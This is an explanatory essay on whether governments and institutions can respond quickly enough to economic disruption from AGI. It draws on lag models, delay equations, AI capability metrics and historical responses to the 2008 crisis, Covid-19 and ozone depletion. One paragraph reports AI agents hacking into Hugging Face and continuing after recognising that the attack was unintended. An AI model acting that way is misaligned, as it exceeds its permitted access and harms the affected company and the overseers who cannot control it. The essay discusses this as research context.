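# Can human institutions respond quickly enough to disruption from artificial general intelligence?

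## What is the problem if AI systems do what they are asked to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. Discussion of its dangers mostly concerns systems that escape their developers' control or people who use them maliciously. A separate worry is that AGI could change the economy, government and culture faster than people can understand and respond to the changes, which could cause harm even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked.

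In an invented country, 300,000 people apply for unemployment benefit each month, and the benefit offices can process 350,000 applications. Reliable AI for office work then comes on the market. Over the next year, firms in insurance, accounting, customer service and administration lawfully replace three million employees with it, at an even pace. The systems settle claims and reconcile accounts correctly, and customers notice little except perhaps lower prices. But if everyone who loses a job applies for benefit, the offices receive 550,000 applications a month, 200,000 more than they can process. At the end of the year, 2.4 million people are waiting for money they are entitled to, and some of them have fallen behind on the rent.

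The training colleges have places for a normal year's intake, and many of their two-year courses lead to jobs that the same firms have just automated. The government would like to hire caseworkers and pay for more places, but it raises much of its money from taxes on wages, and that revenue falls in the same months that applications rise. The firms' higher profits bring in some tax, but later and partly in other countries.

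The numbers in this example are made up, and it is not a forecast (it ignores any new jobs that the cheaper services create, for instance). It shows where the harm arose, which was at the benefit office, where applications came in faster than staff could process them. An engineer who searched the logs of every AI system in the country would find no error. A firm that lays off 300 people adds 300 names to the queue but pays nothing for the resulting delays, so it has no reason to consider them.

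Safeguards inside the models would not have helped. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an essay against the present course of development, argues that labour disruption in general results from permitted uses that earn the providers money, so training a model to refuse bomb recipes does nothing about it. The essay is about a stronger AGI, a highly autonomous system more capable than humans. It also argues that the disruption would come far too fast for society to adjust. That may be right, but the claim needs evidence about how long adjustment takes.

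An AI system is *aligned* when it does what its developers and users intend, which does not guarantee that the combined effect of many such systems is good. An *institution* is a lasting body or set of rules through which people decide and act together, such as a legislature, court, school, firm or benefit system. A *harmful side-effect*, such as the queue, is damage that nobody intended and that arises from AI systems working as asked. *Response time* runs from the start of a problem to the moment a remedy takes effect, so it includes the time people need to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it.

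Misaligned AI is a different problem. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, classed this as a misalignment incident: the agents had recognised that the attack was unintended and continued anyway. Deliberate misuse is different too, because a person wants the harm and the system does as it is told. With misalignment or misuse, somebody can look for a model to retrain or a culprit to stop, but there is neither among the firms in the invented case.

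### Why aligning each system is not enough

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes two uses of the word "misaligned". In the narrow use, a system departs from a target that people fixed beforehand. In the broad use, people call a system misaligned because the outcome was bad. Someone might use the word broadly here and say that an AI which took part in all this was not really aligned, since a system with good values would have cared about the queue. Großmann argues that the broad use makes misalignment a catch-all explanation for failure that no test could refute, and compares it to judging negligence by hindsight when the legal test is what a person could have known at the time. The broad use also leads people to seek a remedy from the AI company, when the problem is a shortage of caseworkers at the benefit office.

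Even if developers built systems that weigh the wider consequences of each job, hardly any single deployment would look worth refusing, although together the deployments produce the backlog. The firm with 300 redundancies, for example, accounts for one in every 8,000 places in the queue. If its AI declined the work, the queue would be 300 places shorter and the firm would lose ground to its competitors.

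A stronger version of the objection is that one developer's model may be at work in thousands of these firms, so the developer could change the total by refusing all of them at once. But other developers would then sell to the same firms unless they also held back. A private company would also, in effect, be setting a country's labour policy. Most people would want a legislature to do that, so how long a legislature takes would still matter.

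Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that a guarantee about each system does not carry over to a group of systems, nor from the group to the society around it. Some of the support comes from experiments with groups of AI agents. In a 2026 study that Großmann cites, Shen and colleagues built multi-agent organisations out of models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. De Marzo and colleagues found in a study of opinion dynamics that pressure to conform can drive a population of agents to the opposite of the position each would take by default. This evidence is limited because, as Großmann concedes, the studies use different notions of alignment and none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

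The examples that involve institutions seem more relevant. Ensign and colleagues studied predictive policing in 2018. Software sends officers to a district, the officers observe more crime there because more of them are looking, and the new records lead the software to send still more. This loop can keep escalating even if the officers accurately record whatever they encounter. Großmann's other example is closer to the benefit office. Anyone could always have submitted hundreds of comments, applications or legal filings, but the work put people off, and many public bodies rely on that. Once AI does the work, the volume can overwhelm an office designed for the amount people could write unaided, even if each filing is lawful and competently written.

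Großmann also considers Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects people and institutions will continue to mediate. Großmann agrees about the mediation, but replies that institutions themselves adapt to new capabilities and incentives, which can create new risks. This reply is rather thin, because mediation protects people only if it happens in time, and Großmann does not try to measure whether it will. The paper does establish that success at alignment would leave this problem open. A reader can accept that claim while rejecting Großmann's two more ambitious theses, that alignment has no clear definition and that nobody can guarantee it in open-ended use.

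### Older versions of the idea

This problem is not unique to AI. The American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term *cultural lag* in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). He divided culture into a material part (tools, machines, buildings) and a non-material part (rules, beliefs, customs), and argued that the material part usually changes first, causing a period of maladjustment until the non-material part catches up. Cars, for example, spread some time before broader roads, traffic rules and separate lanes for horses were introduced, and in the meantime the streets were dangerous for pedestrians and drivers.

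Ogburn's account explains why a technology that works can still do damage for a while, but not how long that period lasts. John Mueller complained in 1938 that sociologists were applying "lag" to things nobody can compare and to gaps nobody can measure. C. Wright Mills added in 1959 that talk of a lag disguises a judgment about what ought to change as a statement about timing. Mills's criticism also applies to AI, because calling institutions "behind" assumes that they should adapt to the technology, when people might prefer to change the technology or its pace.

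David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why societies do not simply act earlier. A technology's effects are hard to predict until it is well developed and widely used (the information problem), but by then it is entrenched, and changing it is difficult and expensive (the power problem). This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. In the invented case, a minister who proposed tripling the number of caseworkers a year in advance would have had no queue to point to. A year later the queue is obvious, but the firms have reorganised around the software and will not readily hire people back.

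Collingridge recommended trial and error, with flexible designs and steps small enough for people to learn from each one. This is sensible when somebody controls the technology's pace. The dilemma alone doesn't establish how much time lies between "too early to know" and "too late to change", and for AI it matters a good deal whether that is ten years or ten months.

Writers on law and regulation later took up a narrower version, the *pacing problem*, which is that technology tends to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Larry Downes, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), contrasted exponential change in technology with incremental change in social, economic and legal systems. This contrast explains why statutes go out of date. It is less useful for explaining the benefit office's difficulty, which is a lack of staff and money under a law that may be adequate. It also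 treats any gap in speed as a problem, though some gaps do little harm.

### Three rates

Progress in AI involves two processes that can move at different rates. Capability improves when developers build models that can do more. *Diffusion*, or adoption, is the spread of those models into use across firms, public bodies and households, and it may trail capability by years. Institutions respond to these changes at a third rate.

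People often mistake evidence about one rate for evidence about another. Rising test scores are evidence about AI capability, but a forecast of unemployment also has to account for adoption. Slow adoption does not show that institutions are keeping up, since they may be slower still. Even if all development stopped tomorrow, firms could go on installing existing models for years. In the invented case, the harm came from firms adopting AI faster than the benefit office could respond. Capability mattered because it limited what the firms could adopt.

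Capability is probably the easiest of the three to measure, but even its figures need careful interpretation. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed human experts on software and reasoning tasks and found that these times strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR added that it was unclear how the rapid growth in time horizons corresponds to real-world impact. The leading models' horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a rate equal to eightfold growth in a year.

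On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

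Doublings of the time horizon are also not equal steps in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

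METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR also noted that further automation of research could make the figure too low. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)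 quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra asking for far more and better concrete evidence.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November 2026, above what the earlier trend predicted. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had 166 in the October edition (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). It is hard to say how big a step eight points is. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the "y" is the vertical axis of a progress chart) argues that test scores can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another. Epoch also gave six models eleven realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and Mantell and Stewart concluded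 that AI could "not yet" automate the organisation.

The writer Ramez Naam sharply criticises these measures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reports that on the companies' own research tasks, AI reaches 80% success only on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that convert Epoch's index into METR's time horizon are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam acknowledges that part of the gap arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may need as little as a tenth as long. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times.

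But the real-world figures are rising too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI was measuring its own products, and results from AI research may not apply to fields such as insurance or accounting. Still, the figures suggest that test scores overstate how much work AI can do unaided today, but that the amount is growing quickly.

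## Why does the speed of change matter, and not only its size?

If the firms in the invented country had replaced the same three million employees over ten years instead of one, about 25,000 people a month would have lost their jobs. The benefit offices would have received 325,000 applications a month, and the staff could have processed all of them. The offices can process 50,000 more applications a month than they usually receive, so no queue forms if the change takes five years or longer. If it takes two years, the queue reaches 1.8 million people, and if it takes one year, 2.4 million.

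Three million people lose their jobs in every version, and some of the harm depends only on that total. But the length of the queue depends on how fast people are laid off compared with how fast the offices can handle their cases.

### A century in ten years

To show how speed affects a whole civilisation, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 all happening in the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been limited to 24 hours, they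 would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology would speed up while human thought, learning and institutional timetables would not, which they call *asymmetric acceleration*. As an equivalent, they imagine a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have about 600 hours a year to understand that year's inventions and decide what to do about them.

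The waking-hours picture is probably the better guide. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days partly because people needed that long to meet, argue and exchange letters, and faster technology would not necessarily have shortened it. If technology sped up and people did not, crises would more likely last about as long as before but come closer together, so the same officials would have to handle several at once.

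Some institutions also have timetables fixed by law. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the FDA, the American drug regulator, which held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The reason may have been a rule that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, which would have applied however quickly the vaccine was invented.

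### Why expect such a speed-up?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who could contribute as much, grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold and the efficiency of running them grows tenfold. AI's growth adds little to the total while AI does a small part of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people do, total research effort grows at close to AI's rate.

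Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working in parallel get in each other's way. Under the paper's growth model, which includes both effects, total effort must rise at least 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. In a conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, effort still rises about ten-million-fold. Even if slow experiments and scarce equipment raised the requirement to 10,000-fold, as the paper allows, the increase in effort would be about a thousand times larger than required.

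This margin matters only if AI reaches the starting point of doing almost all the thinking involved in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that within two decades, but concede that tests of well-defined tasks do not show that a model can choose research directions or coordinate with other teams. Their definition of AGI is also demanding, since it must outperform at least 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They accept that scaling could bring smaller gains than it has so far. They also give only about even odds to a *software feedback loop*, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate, though the conservative scenario does not need one.

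The most disputable premise seems to be that more thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else. Drug trials take time and laboratories need equipment, so additional thinking adds less and less unless the available time and equipment also increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would design better experiments and use equipment more efficiently, and that a century's worth of progress on average does not require a century's worth in every field. Mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly while particle physics made no progress.

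The point about averages supports their claim about progress, but it is less useful for judging whether institutions can cope. A century of new mathematics would not lead anyone to claim benefits. Institutions have to respond to technology that people are using, and much of that needs trials, factories and installation. But an acceleration much smaller than tenfold could still put institutions in difficulty. In the invented country, a queue for benefits forms if the change takes less than five years.

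### The parts of a response

Economists studied the time that responses take because governments try to counteract recessions. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, divided the total delay into three parts, which apply just as well to AI. The *recognition lag* is the time between the start of a problem and its being understood by people who can act. The *decision lag* is the time they take to settle what to do. The *implementation lag* runs from the decision to its effect in the world. (Friedman's own dividing line was the moment of action, so he counted some administrative work, such as printing new tax forms, before it.)

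Suppose the government of the invented country takes six months to see that the queue is not a temporary backlog, eight months to pass a budget for more caseworkers, and ten months to recruit and train them. The response time is 24 months. By then, the layoffs have been over for a year, and the offices have been reducing the queue by 50,000 people a month since they ended. The new caseworkers are late, but they are still useful because 1.8 million people are still waiting.

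A quick decision does not guarantee a quick response. Friedman thought that a central bank could act promptly by buying or selling securities, but that the effects would probably take longest to appear. He thought public spending took longest to arrange but then created jobs almost at once. He admitted that much of this was conjecture. Still, it is a reason to measure response time until people receive the money or find work, rather than until a law passes.

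Friedman preferred responses that start automatically. Unemployment insurance pays out more when more people lose their jobs, without anyone having to recognise a recession. He also thought that good administration could make the processing delay negligible. The invented country's rule also entitles people to money automatically, but processing fails because the number of caseworkers does not rise automatically with the number of claims.

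*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI that acts through robots, divides the delay differently, into observational, institutional and distributive lags. The observational lag corresponds roughly to recognition, and the institutional lag to decision and implementation. The distributive lag is a useful addition because an economy can take a long time to adjust who gains and who loses even after the authorities have acted. The paper proposes ways to measure all three lags but states that there is little direct evidence yet about the use of general-purpose robots.

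### A harm that doubles

In the simplest model of delay, a harm doubles every T months and the response takes L months. By the time the response takes effect, the harm has grown by a factor of 2^(L/T). If both are 24 months, the harm has doubled. If the harm doubles every four months and the response still takes 24, the harm has doubled six times and is 64 times its original size.

| Response time | Harm doubles every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 4 months |
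|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, and a government could easily make the same mistake when deciding how much help to provide. If the harm doubles every four months, it grows 5.7-fold during the 10-month implementation lag alone. A programme large enough to cover all the harm on the day of the vote would cover less than a fifth of it by the time it took effect.

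Cutting the response time from 24 months to 12 reduces the growth from 64-fold to eightfold. A month saved at any stage has the same effect, whether in recognising the problem or recruiting staff.

METR's time horizon doubles every four months, but harm from AI may not grow at the same rate, so the formula can't use that figure to predict that job losses will be 64 times higher in two years. Harm could grow much more slowly because firms take time to adopt a system, or it could jump when a system becomes reliable enough to work without supervision. It also need not grow exponentially. In the invented country, for example, the queue grows by 200,000 people every month for a year and then shrinks. Even a harm that does double must eventually slow down, if only because there are a limited number of people to affect. The formula shows how sensitive the result is to delay while a harm is doubling,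 so applying it requires evidence that the particular harm is doubling.

### When a late response makes things worse

In the doubling model, a late response is less useful than an early one but still better than nothing. Friedman worried in 1948 that it could be worse than nothing. If a policy's effects arrive after the economy has begun to recover, they push the economy too far the other way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the problem can also change while lawmakers are working on it, because major legislation takes years and the best systems improve from month to month. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which such a threshold does not measure.

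In 1953 Friedman expressed his worry as a condition on variance. Take the ups and downs that employment would show without any policy, and call their typical size (the standard deviation) σ_disturbance. The policy adds and removes jobs of its own, with a typical size of σ_policy. The variance of the two together is

σ_disturbance² + σ_policy² + 2ρ·σ_disturbance·σ_policy

where ρ is the correlation between them. It is −1 if the policy always pushes against the disturbance in exact proportion, and +1 if it always pushes the same way. The policy stabilises employment only if the total is less than σ_disturbance², which requires

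ρ < −σ_policy/(2σ_disturbance)

If employment typically swings by 100,000 jobs and the policy's effects are equally large, the correlation between the two has to be below −0.5 for the policy to reduce the swings. A policy with a correlation of −0.3 pushes in the right direction more often than not, yet it increases the typical swing to about 118,000 jobs. With the same correlation but effects only 40% as large, it would reduce the swing slightly, to about 96,000. So a government that cannot time its response well should make it smaller. If the policy's effects are more than twice as large as the original swings, even a perfectly timed policy makes employment less stable.

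A policy meant to steady employment can make its swings larger if it takes effect too late. Suppose employment rises and falls in a regular five-year cycle, and the policy's effect is an exact mirror image of that cycle, but delayed. The policy reduces the swings if the delay is less than ten months, a sixth of the cycle. A delay of 24 months nearly doubles them.

*The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) reviews studies comparing actual monetary policy with a fixed rule for the growth of money, and their results were mixed. Friedman found that a rule would have done better between the world wars. Most studies of the period from the Second World War to the mid-1960s found that central bankers' judgement did better. A study of nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s again favoured the rule. Bordo and Schwartz themselves argue for a rule, which makes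 their report of contrary findings more credible. These results suggest that delay does not always make policy harmful and that policymakers can learn to do better.

It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a policy helped. Friedman's argument depends on the correlation between a policy's effects and what income would have been without the policy, which nobody observes (Peston 1972). Peston also recalls Kareken and Solow's criticism that if monetary policy worked perfectly, the economy would be steady and changes in money would show no correlation with economic activity. Someone looking at the record could then conclude that the policy had done nothing.

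Friedman's condition concerns swings that reverse. If AI permanently eliminates a kind of job, help that arrives two years late misses two years of need but does not push the economy in the wrong direction. A late response does damage when the problem has gone away or changed and the response is hard to undo. The extra caseworkers in the invented country are useful even if they arrive late, because 1.8 million people are still waiting. A new two-year course might do damage if firms automated the job while students were training for it.

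### Acting on old information

Friedman's condition takes the quality of the timing as given. Another model shows how a delay can produce swings on its own, with no outside disturbance after the start. Let x be the distance from where things should be, and suppose that people correct it in proportion to what they observe, but that their observations are τ months old:

x′(t) = −k·x(t−τ)

The left side is the rate at which x changes, and k is the strength of the correction. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) states that kτ must be below π/2, or about 1.57, for x to settle back to zero. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) adds that x returns without overshooting only if kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Between these values, x swings above and below zero by smaller and smaller amounts, and above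 π/2 the swings grow.

A ministry has long been short of 1,000 caseworkers. Each month it hires a quarter of the shortage shown in its latest figures, so k is 0.25. If the figures are three months old, kτ is 0.75. Staffing peaks at about 250 more caseworkers than the ministry needs, then eventually settles at the right level.

If the figures are eight months old, kτ is 2. The shortage is gone by month four, but the figures still show 1,000 vacancies, so the ministry keeps hiring. By month twelve it has 1,500 caseworkers too many. It then lays people off, still relying on old figures, and by month 27 it is short of more than 2,000. With figures that old, the ministry would have to correct less than a fifth of the reported shortage each month to keep the swings between shortage and surplus from growing.

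A real ministry would notice that it had already hired 1,000 people and stop hiring. The equation leaves this out, so it overstates the danger for any organisation that tracks what it has already done. It fits better where many organisations respond to the same outdated figures without coordinating, for example if every college in a country opens courses for the occupation that was short of workers last year.

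A strong response seems best in the doubling model, while a gentle one seems best in the feedback model. In a model that combines the two, the harm grows on its own while people correct it using old information. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the growth, but the delay limits how strong it can safely be. If the harm would double every T months without intervention, no strength of correction works once the delay exceeds about 1.44T. For a harm that doubles every four months, this limit is just under six months. A government could avoid the limit by acting on a forecast of the growth, but the result would then depend on the forecast's accuracy.

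### Starting earlier or working faster

In *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, Kim (2026) uses the Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model to try to work out which part of its response a government should shorten if it can't shorten all of it. The model has two S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. S(t) is how far the technology has spread, and I(t) is how much of it institutions cover. L is the number of years before a law starts to take effect, which Kim treats as the point of 10% coverage, and D is the number of years coverage then takes to reach 90%. The "total social burden" is the gap between the curves, added up over the time when technology is ahead.

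Kim sets L at 1.67 years, the time from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the EU's AI Act entering into force in August 2024. D is two years, the time from then until most of the Act was due to apply. Starting a year earlier reduces the burden by 64.2%, while shortening the rollout from two years to one reduces it by 30.3%. Kim concludes that governments should start early, with guidelines or other non-binding rules if necessary, rather than wait for a perfect law.

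The two-to-one advantage follows almost entirely from a definition. Kim places the midpoint of institutional coverage at L + D/2, so cutting a year from L brings the midpoint a year earlier, while cutting a year from D brings it six months earlier. The burden is roughly the distance between the midpoints of the two curves, so the simulation was almost certain to produce this result. The definition depends on the assumption that a law gives people partial protection while it is coming into force. This is reasonable for some laws, but if nobody is protected until the rollout is complete, saving a year at either stage has the same benefit, as in the doubling model.

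The technology curve is also doubtful. Kim derives its speed from the six-month doubling time of the computing power used to train models, and assumes that this growth turns fully into effects on society, which treats capability as if it were adoption. The resulting curve puts AI at 20% of its eventual spread on the day ChatGPT appeared and at 80% two years later. European lawmakers were also already working on the Act when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, since the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021.

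Kim acknowledges that the model rests on theoretical assumptions and that its percentages are not predictions. The model also subtracts institutional coverage from technological spread, even though the two have no common unit. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a similar gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them, but warn that neither has an agreed measure. They add that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

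Kim's advice to start early may still be right. The main reason to wait is that an early rule may be a bad one, and the model cannot test the advice against that risk because it counts any rule as coverage, whether or not the rule works.

### Failing because change is too fast

In most of these models, the damage shrinks if people eventually catch up. Mathematicians have also studied systems that can adapt to a slow change but fail when the same change comes quickly, and may not recover. This is now usually called *rate-induced tipping*. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls it rate-dependent tipping and gives an example from a simple climate model.

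A ball resting in a bowl roughly illustrates why speed matters. If someone slides the bowl slowly across a table, the ball stays near the bottom however far the bowl goes, but if they jerk it over the same distance, the ball can jump the rim. The ball's resting point at the bottom of the bowl exists the whole time. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) explains that such a system may have no critical level of change, only a critical rate above which it can't keep up with its moving resting point.

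The equation y′ = y² − 1 + r behaves in the same way. Here y is the position of a system relative to its surroundings, which move at a steady speed r. When r is 0, the system rests at y = −1. When r is 0.9, it falls behind but settles at about y = −0.32. When r is 1.1, it never settles, and y grows without limit. *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2018) states more generally that the rate of the change, and not simply its amount, causes the tipping.

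The benefit offices also have a critical rate, 50,000 extra applications a month, but exceeding it is not tipping in this sense, because the queue shrinks once the layoffs end and disappears after another four years. The queue could become permanent if it reduced the number of applications the offices could process. Suppose the pressure led so many caseworkers to resign that the rest could process only 290,000 applications a month. The usual 300,000 would then be too many, and the queue would keep growing after the last layoff. If the same layoffs had been spread over five years, no queue would have formed and caseworkers would not have resigned under the pressure.

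This mechanism is plausible, but none of these papers shows that a benefit system or a legislature works this way. The mathematical results depend on the equations of a particular system and don't transfer easily to others. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023), for instance, found that slowing a change may not save an ecosystem, because only a rate of practically zero avoided tipping in the networks it studied. In the invented country, by contrast, a five-year pace is slow enough. To tell which case a real institution resembles, researchers would need to know how its capacity changes under strain, for example how many caseworkers resign when the queue doubles.

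Such figures are scarce. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses the term "governance latency" for the delay between when a structural problem emerges and when institutions are able to respond, but leaves measuring it to future research. Response time is probably the easiest quantity in these models to estimate from history, since public records often show when the first warnings came, when the decision was made and when help arrived.

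## How quickly have governments responded to past emergencies and to AI?

Governments have responded to some emergencies within weeks and to others only after more than ten years. The dates on which officials recognised a problem, chose a remedy and delivered it show how long each stage took. The measured response time depends heavily on which date is counted as the start of the emergency, as the financial crisis of 2008 illustrates.

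### The bank rescue and the rules that followed

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, using an emergency power the Fed had held since the 1930s. The Treasury had no such power, so it asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, and share prices fell by nearly 9% that day. Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. The first money reached the banks on 28 October, 43 days after Lehman failed.

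Two Treasury officials had prepared for this in April 2008 with a memo called "Break the Glass", which proposed buying $500 billion of bad assets. The Treasury instead put the first money into bank shares. The memo had listed this as an alternative, and the law was broad enough to allow it.

The 43 days are counted from Lehman's failure, which came late in the crisis. In March 2007, Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress that the trouble in risky mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". Credit markets seized up that August. The Federal Reserve took smaller steps, such as cutting interest rates, but the rescue came more than 14 months after the markets seized up, and nearly all of that time was spent recognizing how serious the crisis was.

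The rules meant to prevent another crisis took much longer. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed, and the Act left regulators to write about 390 rules. Five years later they had finished a little under two-thirds of them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A rule on bankers' incentive pay, due in 2011, was still unfinished in 2024. The rescue required a small team at the Treasury to send money to a few large banks, whereas five agencies had to agree on the text of the rule that limits banks' trading on their own account, publish it and answer thousands of comments. They then gave the banks until July 2015 to comply.

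### Covid-19

President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020 and signed the CARES Act two weeks later, about eight weeks after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 30 January. The Act gave most adults $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and opened those benefits to self-employed people. By mid-April the tax authority was paying the $1,200 into people's bank accounts, because it already had millions of account numbers from tax returns.

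Unemployment benefits were slower. New claims rose from about 280,000 a week to more than three million, and to about six million the week after. Many state offices ran on decades-old software, and Congress settled on a flat $600 partly because those systems could not calculate a percentage of each worker's former wage. The Labor Department's inspector general later found that states took an average of 38 days to make their first payment to a self-employed person, and many applicants waited far longer. This is the closest real case to the invented benefit office, because the law and the money were in place within two weeks of the emergency declaration and the delay was in processing the claims.

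The vaccine was authorised quickly by normal standards. The dates give only limited support to the suggestion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the 15-day notice rule delayed the meeting of the FDA's advisers. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first results on 9 November 2020 but did not apply for authorisation until 20 November, after they had collected the safety data the FDA wanted. The FDA then scheduled the meeting for 10 December, 20 days later, which was longer than the rule required. Its staff spent that time checking the trial data, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the day after the meeting. The British regulator had been reviewing data as they came in and authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, so organising the review differently might have saved about nine days.

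### Ozone

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Governments did not sign an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, until September 1987. The treaty took effect in 1989, and rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover fully around 2066.

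The delay was partly due to real uncertainty. Estimates of eventual ozone loss rose and fell during those years, and nobody reported the hole over Antarctica until May 1985. Manufacturers also contributed by opposing limits for most of the period, though they softened once substitutes looked feasible. Governments signed the treaty in 1987 without waiting for certainty, while scientists were still taking the measurements that tied the hole to CFCs. The treaty initially planned to halve consumption and included regular reviews, and in 1990 governments strengthened it to a complete phase-out.

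### What the fast responses had in common

Visible crises sped up some responses. The House reversed itself within four days of the fall in share prices, and the treaty came about two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. In the decade before that discovery, governments had only promised to cooperate. But visibility is not enough to ensure a quick response. In April 2020 it was obvious that millions of people had just lost their jobs, yet many of them waited months for benefits.

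Governments can respond faster when an agency already has the legal authority to act, because it doesn't have to wait for a legislature. The Federal Reserve rescued AIG in a day, while the Treasury needed a new law and took six weeks. But existing authority only shortens the time it takes to decide. The state unemployment offices had all the authority they needed from 27 March and still needed time to carry out the decision.

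Ready plans probably mattered less than the other features. The Treasury changed its plan within two weeks of getting the money. The CARES Act had no comparable memo behind it, although the tax authority knew how to send the payments because Congress had authorized similar ones in 2001 and 2008.

Remedies that only required money generally arrived sooner than new rules did. But the $1,200 payments arrived sooner than the unemployment benefits, though both came from the same Act, because the tax authority already knew who qualified and where to send the money. State offices had to establish this for millions of people, many of whom had never claimed before. Speed seems to depend on how many new decisions officials have to make before help can go out. A bank rescue requires a few dozen, a flat payment hardly any, and unemployment benefits at least one for every applicant.

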